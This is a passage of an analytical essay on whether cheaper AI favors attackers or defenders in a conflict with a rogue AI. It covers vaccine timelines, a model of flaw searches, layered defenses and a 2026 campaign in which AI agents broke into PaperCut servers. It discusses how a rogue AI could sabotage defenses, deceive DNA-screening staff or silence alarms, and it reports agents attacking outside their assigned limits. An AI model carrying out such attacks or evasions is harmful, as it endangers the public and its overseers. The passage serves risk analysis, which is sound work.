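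Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI takeover, objected that people rarely build defenses before they need them. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. The lack of such a tool is evidence against the idea that defensive tools appear automatically as AI improves, though one example doesn't prove that defenses always come late.

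### What a lead is worth

Kokotajlo feared that even if a trustworthy second-best AI existed, it probably couldn't overcome a six-month lead. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had aligned AI. But he expected the extra work of alignment to set a company back by more than three months.

Simple arithmetic shows how much inference efficiency such a delay costs. Suppose that efficiency grows g-fold a year and that one side gets every improvement t years after the other. When the leader's efficiency has reached gᵀ, the follower's is gᵀ⁻ᵗ, so the leader is ahead by a factor of

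gᵀ / gᵀ⁻ᵗ = gᵗ

| Delay | Growth of 3-fold a year | Growth of 13-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 3.6 times |
| 1 year | 3 times | 13 times |

The 13-fold rate is the average annual fall in price, which may overstate the growth in efficiency. The delay is the same in both columns, but it matters more when progress is faster. This is true whichever side is ahead, so faster progress also makes a lead more valuable to defenders. AI laboratories had such a lead with some security flaws in 2026.

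In the earlier example, the defenders had 50 copies for each copy of the rogue AI. At 13-fold growth, a six-month lead for the rogue AI would reduce that ratio to about 14 to 1, while a six-month lead for the defenders would raise it to 180 to 1. To cancel a 50-to-1 advantage completely, the rogue AI would need a lead of

t = ln 50 / ln g

which is about 18 months at 13-fold growth and more than three and a half years at 3-fold growth. At these speeds, then, a few months' lead doesn't outweigh a large advantage in hardware.

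Progress in the scenario is much faster. Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency would triple each year with human researchers alone. Research that goes 25 times as fast fits about 4.2 years of ordinary progress into two months, so a two-month lead would mean 3 to the power of 4.2, or about 100, times the efficiency. This is why Kokotajlo worries about delays that would hardly matter in most industries. The summary on the AI 2027 website applies the same reasoning to the public, which would be only months behind the companies' secret models but very far behind in capability.

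The formula treats the delay as fixed, which it may not be. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, Buterin explained that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, even a small lead grows into a larger and larger ratio. The worst case is a sudden leap that lets its discoverer find all the other improvements before anyone else. With a 25-fold speedup against DeepCent's 10-fold, OpenBrain pulls further ahead every month. Theft and publication can shrink the lead, since a follower can get in a day what took the leader a year to discover.

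Efficiency is also a poor measure of new abilities. Agent-3 can't understand some of Agent-4's work, and running ten times as many copies of Agent-3 might not help. Extra labor doesn't always produce proportional results, either. Agent-4's 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human thinking speed, so they do the thinking of 15 million researchers. But they speed up overall algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because they have to wait for experiments that need scarce computing power.

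Finally, a lead is useful only if its owner can use it before the other side catches up. Davidson argued that a takeover and the physical defenses against it would both take years, so being six months behind seemed tolerable. The scenario's dates support him, because Agent-5 exists by November 2027 and the final attack comes about two and a half years later. A trustworthy AI six months behind would have two years to help people prepare, if the leader didn't stop it. Kokotajlo's best reply is that a stronger AI could sabotage those preparations or think of an attack that the weaker one had missed. In that case, the quality of an AI's ideas would matter more than the number of its copies.

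### What AI can speed up in making a vaccine

The first COVID-19 vaccines are one test of how quickly extra thinking can lead to protection. Moderna, an American company, developed one of them with government scientists.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 11 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| January 13 | Moderna and its partners settle on a vaccine design | 2 |
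| February 7 | Moderna completes the first batch for human trials | 27 |
| March 16 | The first volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| July 27 | The large final trial begins | 198 |
| November 16 | Moderna announces the first results on effectiveness | 310 |
| December 18 | American regulators authorize the vaccine | 342 |

British regulators authorized the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on December 2, after 326 days. An AI that designed Moderna's vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 342. AI could contribute more than this suggests, because the design took two days only after years of research on related coronaviruses. For an unfamiliar disease, AI might quickly do much of the equivalent research.

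The trials are harder to shorten. Moderna's final trial had about 30,000 volunteers, who received two doses four weeks apart. The company then had to wait until enough of them had caught the disease to compare the vaccinated group with the placebo group. AI can help plan a trial, find volunteers and analyze the data, but it can't make side effects appear sooner.

Making vaccines and giving them to people also takes time, and a vaccine, like a software patch, protects no one until it is used. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorizations, just under 60 percent of the world's people had received at least one dose. In low-income countries, fewer than 10 percent had.

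In 2021 the G7 governments backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have safe and effective vaccines ready within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international partnership that funds vaccine research, had proposed the goal. The plan depends mostly on preparation. Researchers develop and test prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, hospitals agree in advance to take part in trials, and manufacturers keep production lines ready. When a new disease appears, scientists adapt a prototype they already understand. The 100 days don't include the time needed to vaccinate billions of people.

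Much of science has the same bottleneck. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41 percent of them said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had shifted toward later stages such as experiments and data collection. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

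The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. A longer backlog also isn't necessarily bad, because scientists with more ideas can choose better ones to test. But one would expect a longer backlog if AI reduced the work of generating ideas much faster than the work of running experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

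Companies that sell AI describe the same limit. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions. According to a news report on that study, Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), it estimates that AI could eventually multiply scientific output by up to 16, but that with current technology the gain is about twofold in computational fields, and laboratory work holds back biology and chemistry. In OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. They warned that gains in only some tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

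### When an equal gain favors one side

Attackers face physical steps too. Someone who wants to cause a pandemic must obtain materials and equipment, do laboratory work that often fails, and avoid getting caught. But unlike defenders, an attacker doesn't have to prove that a product is safe or deliver it to billions of people, so AI may be unable to speed up a larger share of the defenders' work.

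If a project needs a months of thinking and b months of physical work, and AI makes the thinking g times as fast, the project takes

a / g + b

months. In an invented example, attackers and defenders start on the same day, and AI then speeds up both sides' thinking tenfold.

| | Thinking | Physical work | Total before the gain | Total after the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers | 12 months | 2 months | 14 months | 3.2 months |
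| Defenders | 2 months | 10 months | 12 months | 10.2 months |

Before the gain, the defenders finish two months before the attackers. After it, they finish seven months after them, even though AI sped up both sides' thinking by the same factor. Swapping the two rows would make the gain help the defenders. The swapped version might describe an AI that needs years to build a robot army, if its opponents could protect themselves mainly by writing better software. For biological weapons, the original version seems closer to the truth.

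Defenders can respond by slowing the attackers' physical work. For instance, companies that sell synthetic DNA can check who their customers are and what they order. A rogue AI with ten times as many copies still has to get past those checks, though it can spend more effort deceiving the people who run them.

Defenders can also do their own physical work early. Air filters, ultraviolet lamps and virus detectors installed in advance work from the first day of an outbreak, even if nobody has identified the disease. Buterin calls this approach armoring the sheep rather than hunting the wolves. Filters and lamps also don't depend on an AI's loyalty once people have checked and installed them. A networked virus detector is less reliable, because a hostile AI might suppress its alarm.

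Kokotajlo also prefers armor where it is practical. But he pointed out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor wouldn't be feasible. For superintelligent AI, he thinks the best strategy is to ensure that the most powerful systems are always aligned. Early protection against disease is easier to justify, since air-cleaning equipment would also prevent ordinary infections. But people have to pay for the equipment and install it years before they know whether an attack will come.

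## A model of attackers and defenders searching for software flaws

Software is a simpler test of the symmetry argument than vaccines, because attackers and defenders both start by searching programs for vulnerabilities and can use the same AI model to do it. Garfinkel and Dafoe modeled this search in 2019 and found that equal gains for both sides help the attacker at first and the defender later.

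### How the model works

In the model, the attacker looks for zero days, which are vulnerabilities that a program's developers and users don't know about. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, for example, exploited four of them in Windows. The defender is everyone who wants the flaws fixed, including the developer, the customers and outside researchers.

Let N be the number of flaws in the software, A the attacker's effort and D the defender's effort. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

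S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which equals A until it has found them all. The second is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Because the two sides search independently, this share is also the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw the attacker has found.

To simplify their model, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that what one side finds is unrelated to what the other finds, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that each flaw takes the same effort to find until all of them are known. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, which ignores the time people need to write and install a patch.

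Take a program with 100 flaws and an attacker who always puts in a tenth of the defender's effort.

| Defender's effort D | Attacker's effort A | Share of flaws the defender misses | Flaws only the attacker knows, S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 99% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 50 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

The ratio of effort is 10 to 1 in every row, so under the symmetry argument the last column should never change. Instead it rises and then falls. With A = D/10, the formula becomes

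S = (D / 10) × (1 − D / N)

and its slope is zero at D = N/2. The peak is at the same place for any fixed ratio, as long as the attacker doesn't put in more than twice the defender's effort. Its height depends on the size of the problem. With 10,000 flaws and the same 10-to-1 ratio, the attacker would have 250 unknown flaws at the peak.

Whether a productivity gain helps the defender depends on how many flaws the defender already finds. If both sides become g times as productive, S falls only if D was above N / (g + 1) before the gain. For a tenfold gain and 100 flaws, this threshold is about 9. A defender who finds 5 flaws before the gain is worse off after it, because S rises from about 0.5 to 2.5. A defender who finds 10 before the gain can find all 100 after it. But efficiency usually improves in steps, so even for this second defender, S rises to its peak before it falls.

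An attacker may also need only one flaw. To stop a rogue AI in that position, the defender has to find nearly all the flaws. If both sides find exactly the expected number, the probability that the attacker has at least one flaw the defender missed is 90 percent at D = 10 and 97 percent at D = 50. It is still 63 percent at D = 90, although S is back to 0.9, and drops to about 10 percent at D = 99.

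### Gaps and saturation

When both sides search only a little, they rarely look in the same place, so the defender has missed nearly every flaw the attacker finds. As both sides search more, the attacker at first finds more flaws that the defender has missed. Eventually the defender finds nearly all the flaws, leaving few for the attacker to exploit.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A small army can't hold a whole border, so the attacker can concentrate on a weak stretch. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of this gap in 1940. If both sides had had twice the resources, France might have closed it.

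The pattern appears whenever four conditions hold:

- A defender who fully covers a point is safe there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- With less investment, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can use.
- The attack as a whole succeeds to the extent that it succeeds at individual points.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition, because defensive missiles would get in each other's way before they could form a wall around a ship. If each one has a 70 percent chance of stopping its target and the ship fires two at every incoming missile, 9 percent get through, which is 9 out of 100 or 90 out of 1,000. Equal growth therefore helps the attacker at every scale, because more missiles get through even though the percentage stays the same.

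Biological weapons may not meet the first condition, since knowing about a pathogen doesn't make anyone safe from it. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable AI for predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model helped to create. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offense already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The reassuring half of the curve therefore applies to software, but not to every weapon a rogue AI might use.

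### Changing the assumptions

Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to their assumptions, such as allowing for overlapping discoveries and diminishing returns, though both changes affect how dangerous the peak is and when it comes.

Overlap between the flaws the two sides find helps the defender. In the extreme case, both sides find the same flaws in the same order, starting with the easiest. An attacker with a tenth of the defender's effort would then never find a flaw the defender hadn't already found, and S would be zero in every row of the table. Human experts seem to be far from this extreme. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart, examined real zero days. Motherboard summarized the main result in its headline, *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

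AI could increase the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized tools may find more of the same flaws than people using their own methods do. Two copies of one model reading the same code would probably notice many of the same mistakes. An attacker can reduce the overlap by searching obscure code that defenders are likely to have skipped, so the benefit to defenders depends partly on how well they hide what they have checked.

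Diminishing returns delay saturation. In one simple version, each unit of effort turns up a random flaw, which the same side may already have found. The share of flaws the defender misses is then e^(−D/N), which never reaches zero. With 100 flaws and the same 10-to-1 ratio, S peaks at about 3.5 when D is roughly 95. It is still 1.3 at D = 300 and 0.3 at D = 500. S still rises and then falls, but the defender needs several times as much effort to bring it back down.

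New code keeps adding flaws, so defenders have to keep searching. If developers add m flaws a month and defenders find a share q of all the flaws present each month, the number left over settles at

m × (1 − q) / q

If ten new flaws appear each month and defenders find half of all existing flaws each month, the number remaining settles at ten. If AI raises the share they find to 90 percent, the number falls to about one. But if AI also lets companies write ten times as much code with the same density of flaws, it settles at about eleven, slightly more than before. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect defense to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders find a large majority of the flaws and do so faster than new ones appear.

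### Where real software lies on the curve

Nobody knows N for any large program, so a count of discoveries can't show how close the defenders are to saturation. Sixteen new flaws might be most of what was left or a tiny fraction of it. Overlap is more informative, because if the two sides search independently, the share of the attackers' flaws that the defenders also find estimates D/N. The rare rediscoveries in the RAND study therefore suggest that defenders were near the left end of the curve in 2017. If they found one in twenty of the attackers' flaws, a tenfold gain for both sides would have left attackers with about five times as many flaws that the defenders hadn't found.

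As late as 2025, AI contributed little to the search for unknown flaws. *BountyBench* (2025) tested eight AI agents on real software. Without hints about what to look for, six had success rates statistically indistinguishable from zero. The agents did much better at patching flaws that people had described to them, with a median success rate of up to 90.6 percent. This would favor defenders if finding flaws had stayed difficult for AI.

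By 2026, both defenders and attackers had started using AI to find software flaws. That year Microsoft introduced MDASH, a system of several AI models that found 16 new vulnerabilities in the networking code of Windows, four of them critical, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. In the same week, Google's security researchers confirmed the first known case of attackers using an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day vulnerability.

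Other programs may already be closer to saturation. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, ran Anthropic's Mythos model on curl's 178,000 lines of code and concluded that the results were no more advanced than those of existing tools. Earlier searches may have left little to find, or Mythos may be less capable than its reputation suggests. Resilient Cyber also mentions a security company's finding that one of the model's celebrated discoveries was a known flaw from its training data. One program isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but popular, well-maintained code would plausibly reach saturation long before the neglected software in an office printer or a water plant.

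Cheaper inference lets both sides run more copies of the same model, which increases A and D. But N depends on what anyone is able to find, so a smarter model may increase it by noticing kinds of flaws that earlier models couldn't. A program that looked saturated could then return to the left side of the curve. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe similarly distinguished growth in quantity, whose effects people can partly predict, from new kinds of capability, whose effects they usually can't.

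Experts disagree about whether saturation is possible. The security expert Bruce Schneier has suggested that developers will eventually be able to find and patch every vulnerability in a piece of software. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) considers the supply of flaws in complex software "effectively inexhaustible" as long as companies keep developing software as they do now. Schneier's suggestion, like Buterin's similar hope, is easier to believe for small programs.

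### When defenders can't afford to check everything

Withers also gives an economic reason why defenders might stay on the wrong side of the peak. Older security tools cost almost nothing to run, so defenders could use them everywhere, but the most capable AI models need a lot of computation for each task. Defenders may not be able to afford to run such a model on all their software, while attackers can pick a small part of it and spend heavily there.

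In an invented example of falling prices, defenders have 10,000 programs and $1 million to check them with the best available model. An attacker has $10,000 and chooses programs at random. Checking a program costs $10,000 at first, and the price falls tenfold a year, the minimum rate Withers gives for AI of constant capability.

| Months from now | Price per program | Programs defenders check | Programs the attacker checks | Programs only the attacker checks |
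| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $10,000 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | $1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 9 |
| 20 | about $200 | 5,000 | 50 | 25 |
| 24 | $100 | 10,000 | 100 | 0 |

The attacker's opportunities follow the same curve as before, growing for 20 months and disappearing four months later. Throughout, the defenders have 100 times as much money as the attacker. An attacker who knew which programs the defenders had skipped would do even better until the end. In the third row, for example, it would have 50 exposed programs instead of 25.

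In this example, price cuts alone would therefore resolve Withers's concern within two years. But AI companies keep launching better models at high prices. If each new model finds flaws that cheaper ones miss, the defenders are back in the first row for those flaws. The developer could prevent this by giving defenders access to the new model before attackers have it.

The example also exaggerates the defenders' costs, because thousands of companies use the same operating systems and open-source components, and a single search can protect all of them. Attackers who work in secret find it harder to share what they learn. Withers acknowledges that defenders can pool their findings and that AI has helped them on balance so far. The report gives more space to how this could change because the change would be so damaging, and Withers does not claim that the evidence for it is stronger.

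### Conditions for a defensive gain

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a more general assessment published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one, and concluded that the field was too varied for a single answer. Lohn argued in a shorter companion, *Anticipating AI’s Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), that for defenders to gain more than attackers, AI must do defensive work reliably and defenders must keep up with the faster discovery of flaws and new methods of attack.

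Reliability matters more to defenders because a bad patch can cause the damage it was supposed to prevent, whereas an attacker can usually try again. Hacking contests between AI agents support this. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which covers 46 team deployments, agents succeeded more often at patching systems than at breaking into them. Once the defending agents also had to keep their services running, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

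To help defenders keep up, Lohn recommends more funding for "live patching", which repairs software without switching it off, and for software whose security can be proved mathematically. A proof rules out the flaws it covers no matter how many copies of an AI an attacker runs, so it can help defenders reach saturation without searching harder. But only a few small pieces of software have such proofs.

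If both conditions hold, defenders can use their control over their own systems to slow attackers down. They can limit suspicious connections or require a person's approval before anyone deletes important files. They can also run powerful AI on large servers, while an attacker inside their network may have to use a small model on a hijacked machine to avoid setting off alarms. Cheaper inference weakens this last advantage, because a model that once needed a server may later fit on the hijacked machine. Defenders could already run that model, so they gain less.

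*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is relevant only if companies invest in defense, so even favorable conditions don't help those that spend nothing. In the model's notation, A grows tenfold while D stays the same. A company can benefit from other people's searches of widely used software, but nobody else is likely to check a program the company wrote for itself ten years ago.

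Defenders can also protect a system in which they haven't found all the flaws. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models several layers of defense, such as passwords, firewalls and restricted permissions. If each of m layers fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of a attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − p^m)^a

which is close to a × p^m when it is small. With ten layers that each fail 43 percent of the time, five attempts have a total chance of about 0.1 percent. Ten times as many attempts raise it to about 1 percent, and three more layers bring it back below 0.1 percent. A tenfold increase in the attacker's copies is therefore no disaster for defenders who can add good layers.

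Lohn also considers layers that only delay an attacker until someone notices. If attack and detection both become ten times as fast, each attack is as likely to succeed as before. But the attacker can make ten times as many attempts in a year, so an equal gain still hurts the defenders somewhat. If the average time to detect an intruder equals the time to break one layer, two or three more layers would again make up for this. Unequal gains matter much more. With ten layers, if detection becomes half as fast relative to attack, a single attack becomes almost 150 times as likely to succeed.

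These results are more encouraging than Garfinkel and Dafoe's, but they depend on the layers failing independently. One flaw in a program that controls several layers could defeat them all at once. Extra layers also annoy users and slow work, which limits how many a company will accept. Lohn was less confident a few months earlier. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarizes an op-ed in which Lohn warned that layered defense was breaking down against adaptive attackers working at large scale. The later paper includes attackers who learn from their attempts, and finds that layers can still hold if defenders have a fair chance of detecting each attempt.

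### Whether extra inference helps attackers more

In the models so far, more AI effort produces results for both sides. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tests this assumption by measuring how AI agents' scores change with spending. The attack test, Cybench, has 39 challenges in which an agent must break into a system or solve a similar puzzle to get a hidden piece of text. The defense test has 31 questions about two past intrusions at a fictional company, which the agent answers by searching the company's security records.

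Most runs had a limit of $2.10 per task. The researchers then rescored the results, counting every task that had cost more than $0.80 as a failure, which shows how much the additional spending achieved.

| Model | Attack score at $0.80 | Attack score, full run | Defense score at $0.80 | Defense score, full run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
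| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 73.8% | 77.8% |

Extra spending helped attack much more than defense for the first two models, but it helped defense more for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro can't be included in this comparison because its attack run had a limit of only $0.75. The evidence that extra inference favors attack comes from two of the three comparable models.

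Even those two need some care, because Opus had little room to improve on defense, where it already scored 91.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 had little room to improve on attack. DeepSeek V4 Flash is the better example because it had plenty of room on defense. When Kassianik and colleagues ran it again with a limit of $4.20, its defense score rose only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent, well within the margin of error.

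They attribute the difference to how agents use a larger budget. An agent that makes a false start on an attack task can spend more to try something else, but an agent that has overlooked the important record in an investigation often just runs more searches. If this is right, cheaper inference won't help such defenders much until their models get better at choosing where to look.

The defense questions were also public and old, and some models knew many of the answers. Given only the questions and no records, Opus earned 50.0 percent of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9 percent. More spending can't improve an answer that a model has memorized. Investigating a past break-in is also a different task from finding flaws before an attack, so the result doesn't show that extra inference is wasted on the defensive search in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

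Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of its attempts at the attack challenges. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, refused none and solved 86.4 percent at an average cost of $1.45 per solved challenge. Attackers can therefore get this level of skill even when the best commercial models refuse to help.

### Whether the balance ever changes

Maxwell Tabarrok uses history to defend the symmetry argument. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and criminals now carry more computing power in their pockets than IBM had ever produced by then. Yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any visible rise in biological attacks. War deaths per person fluctuated widely between 1400 and 2013 but show almost no long-run trend. Tabarrok suggests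 that the balance is stable because every attacker is also a defender. Hackers need secure computers, and invaders have to hold what they conquer.

A published reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, gives four reasons to find this less reassuring. Deaths in war don't measure the balance between offense and defense, because a strong defense can produce long and bloody wars, as in 1914. A temporary advantage may be enough for a takeover, and states that lost everything to a stronger neighbor gained nothing from the neighbor's later troubles. An AI might not need to defend itself against weapons that harm only humans. The worst wars have also become deadlier: before 1600 no conflict killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but several in each later century did.

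The last reason is the weakest. One reader pointed out that wars now involve more of the planet at once. The English Civil War may have killed 4.5 percent of the people in the countries that fought it, but it hardly affected the global figure. The third reason applies better to pathogens than to hacking, because a rogue AI also runs on software and has to protect that software from the same kinds of attack.

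The second reason is the strongest, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve shows how such a temporary advantage could arise even if both sides always gain equally. A peak lasting a year or two would be almost invisible in a graph covering six centuries. Tabarrok's computing example also doesn't test the effect of cheap AI labor, because skilled people still had to do much of the searching for flaws even as computers became ten million times cheaper. As late as 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote that manual testing consistently found vulnerabilities that automated tools missed. The supply of experts grew far more slowly than the supply of computing power, so for most of that period neither side moved far along the curve.

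## The PaperCut attacks of August 2026 and the time it takes to install fixes

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out the time people need to install a patch, and attackers can use that time. In August 2026, an attacker with a large team of AI agents broke into hundreds of organizations through flaws in PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printers. PaperCut's developers had already released a patch, but the victims hadn't installed it.

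### The campaign

GreyNoise, a security company that runs decoy systems to observe attackers, had been tracking one of the attacker's internet addresses since early July and reconstructed most of the campaign.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| August 27 | PaperCut publishes its security advisory |
| August 31, 14:45 | The operator creates an empty workspace |
| August 31, 18:40 | First break-in at a real victim, in Australia |
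| August 31, 21:00 | Full control of that victim's network |
| September 1, 08:30 | The mass campaign begins, with 11 organizations in 26 seconds |
| September 1, 23:12 | More than 223 PaperCut servers broken into |
| September 2, 15:46 | Last recorded break-in |

The operator, who probably speaks Russian, used hundreds of agents. They ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes the model as cheap and open-weight. If the model is open-weight, no AI company could have stopped the campaign by closing an account or training its newest model to refuse.

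The agents broke into at least 440 servers, which GreyNoise traced to 395 named organizations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers, 204, belonged to schools, universities and other educational institutions, probably because so many of PaperCut's customers are in education. The agents collected login details from 280 of the servers but gained full control of the organization's network in only 12 cases, which took between 5 and 144 minutes each. GreyNoise attributes delays of several days at other victims to the operator's inaction, so the remaining networks weren't necessarily secure. At least one attempt did fail because the target was behind a firewall run by the internet company Cloudflare.

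### What carries over to rogue AI

The PaperCut attacks were a case of human misuse. A person chose the target software, supplied the servers and accounts, and decided which break-ins to follow up. About 80 minutes in, the system stopped to ask the operator for permission to continue. A rogue AI would have to get its own servers and make these decisions itself without attracting attention. But the agents' speed and low cost don't depend on who directs them. One person with a few hundred agents did work that would once have needed a skilled team, and a rogue AI with as many copies could presumably do the same.

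The operator had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and China, but GreyNoise counted 20 compromised servers in eight of those countries, including nine in South Africa. GreyNoise doesn't know why. Some of these cases could be mistakes, since the agents relied on a free database to work out where each server was. The attacks show that someone who launches hundreds of agents may not be able to control where they attack, though it would be a stretch to call this rebellion.

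In another case, the human did even less. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an operator whose DeepSeek agent looked for targets, gathered tools and began attacks without human intervention. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), the agent started from a single prompt. When its first targets looked unpromising, it compared ten families of products to find one with more potential victims. Cheap AI can therefore already choose targets as well as attack them, although ordinary secure settings stopped this agent and it had less success than the PaperCut agents.

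### How an equal speed-up can lengthen exposure

As with vaccines, AI speeds up the analysis more than the steps that follow it. An attacker's preparation is mostly analysis, but defenders must also test the patch on their own systems, find a time to restart important machines, and reach computers that are switched off or forgotten.

Suppose a defender and an attacker learn of a flaw on the same day. The defender needs 10 days to write a fix and 20 days to test and install it. The attacker needs 25 days of pure analysis to prepare an attack. The attack is ready on day 25 and the fix is in place on day 30, so the systems are exposed for 5 days. Now suppose AI speeds up writing the fix and analyzing the flaw equally, but not testing and installation.

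| Speed-up for both sides | Fix in place | Attack ready | Time exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Day 30 | Day 25 | 5 days |
| 2-fold | Day 25 | Day 12.5 | 12.5 days |
| 10-fold | Day 21 | Day 2.5 | 18.5 days |
| 100-fold | Day 20.1 | Day 0.25 | 19.85 days |

The numbers are invented, but 25 days is not an unusual time for a human expert. Ezra and Zhang cite a median of 22 days from the 2017 RAND study of zero days. If writing the fix takes w days, installing it i days and preparing the attack a days, and AI makes the first and last of these g times as fast, the exposure is

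i − (a − w) / g

or zero if the result is negative. As g grows, the exposure approaches i, the time it takes to install the fix. In the example it can never exceed 20 days, and a tenfold gain already brings it close to that limit. Further gains make little difference.

The tenfold gain helps the defenders if they have more analysis to do than the attacker. If the fix took 40 days to write instead of 10, the gain would cut the time the systems are exposed from 35 days to 21.5, which is still about as long as installation takes.

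In the PaperCut case, the attacker started only after the patch was out. A published patch helps attackers because it reveals what the developers changed. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, another investigation of the campaign, found files in which the agents had compared patched and unpatched versions of the program. The defender's 10 days of writing the patch therefore no longer count, and the systems are safe only if the patch is installed before the attacker finishes the analysis. In the example, installation takes 20 days. Before the gain, the attacker's analysis takes 25 days, so the defender finishes 5 days earlier. After a tenfold gain, the analysis takes 2.5 days, and the systems are exposed for 17.5 days.

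### Automatic updates

If installation is the slow step, defenders can gain more by speeding it up than by running more AI. With automatic updates that install each fix within a day of its release, the defender and the attacker would again start on the same day.

| | No speed-up | 10-fold speed-up | 100-fold speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Installation takes 20 days | Exposed for 5 days | Exposed for 18.5 days | Exposed for 19.85 days |
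| Installation takes 1 day | Safe with 14 days to spare | Safe with half a day to spare | Exposed for 0.85 days |

In this example, automatic updates limit the exposure to one day, however fast the attacker becomes. An agent that breaks into 11 organizations in 26 seconds can still do a lot in one day, though far less than in 20 days.

Many organizations have good reasons to test a patch first. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Attackers can also slip harmful code into an update. Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, has linked a North Korean group to break-ins at popular libraries of code that developers use in their own programs. A company that installs every new version within a day would be just as quick to install one containing harmful code. Updating a small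 share of machines first reduces both risks but takes longer.

Automatic updates can't help a machine whose manufacturer no longer issues any. Ezra and Zhang mention attacks in the fall of 2026 on supermarket refrigerator controllers that no longer received updates and whose weaknesses had been public for months. Owners of such machines have to disconnect them, put other protection around them or replace them, and cheaper inference does little to speed up that physical work.

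### Writing code and releasing it

The example assumes that AI speeds up writing a fix as much as it speeds up the attacker's analysis. That is plausible for the writing alone, which the agents in *BountyBench* already did well. But a developer also has to check that the fix removes the whole flaw and breaks nothing else.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a 2026 study by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted didn't rise. This suggests that faster work need not be sloppier, which is encouraging for defenders. But developers under orders to double their output may split their work into smaller changes, and a firm reverts only the mistakes that somebody notices, while a subtle security flaw can go unnoticed for years.

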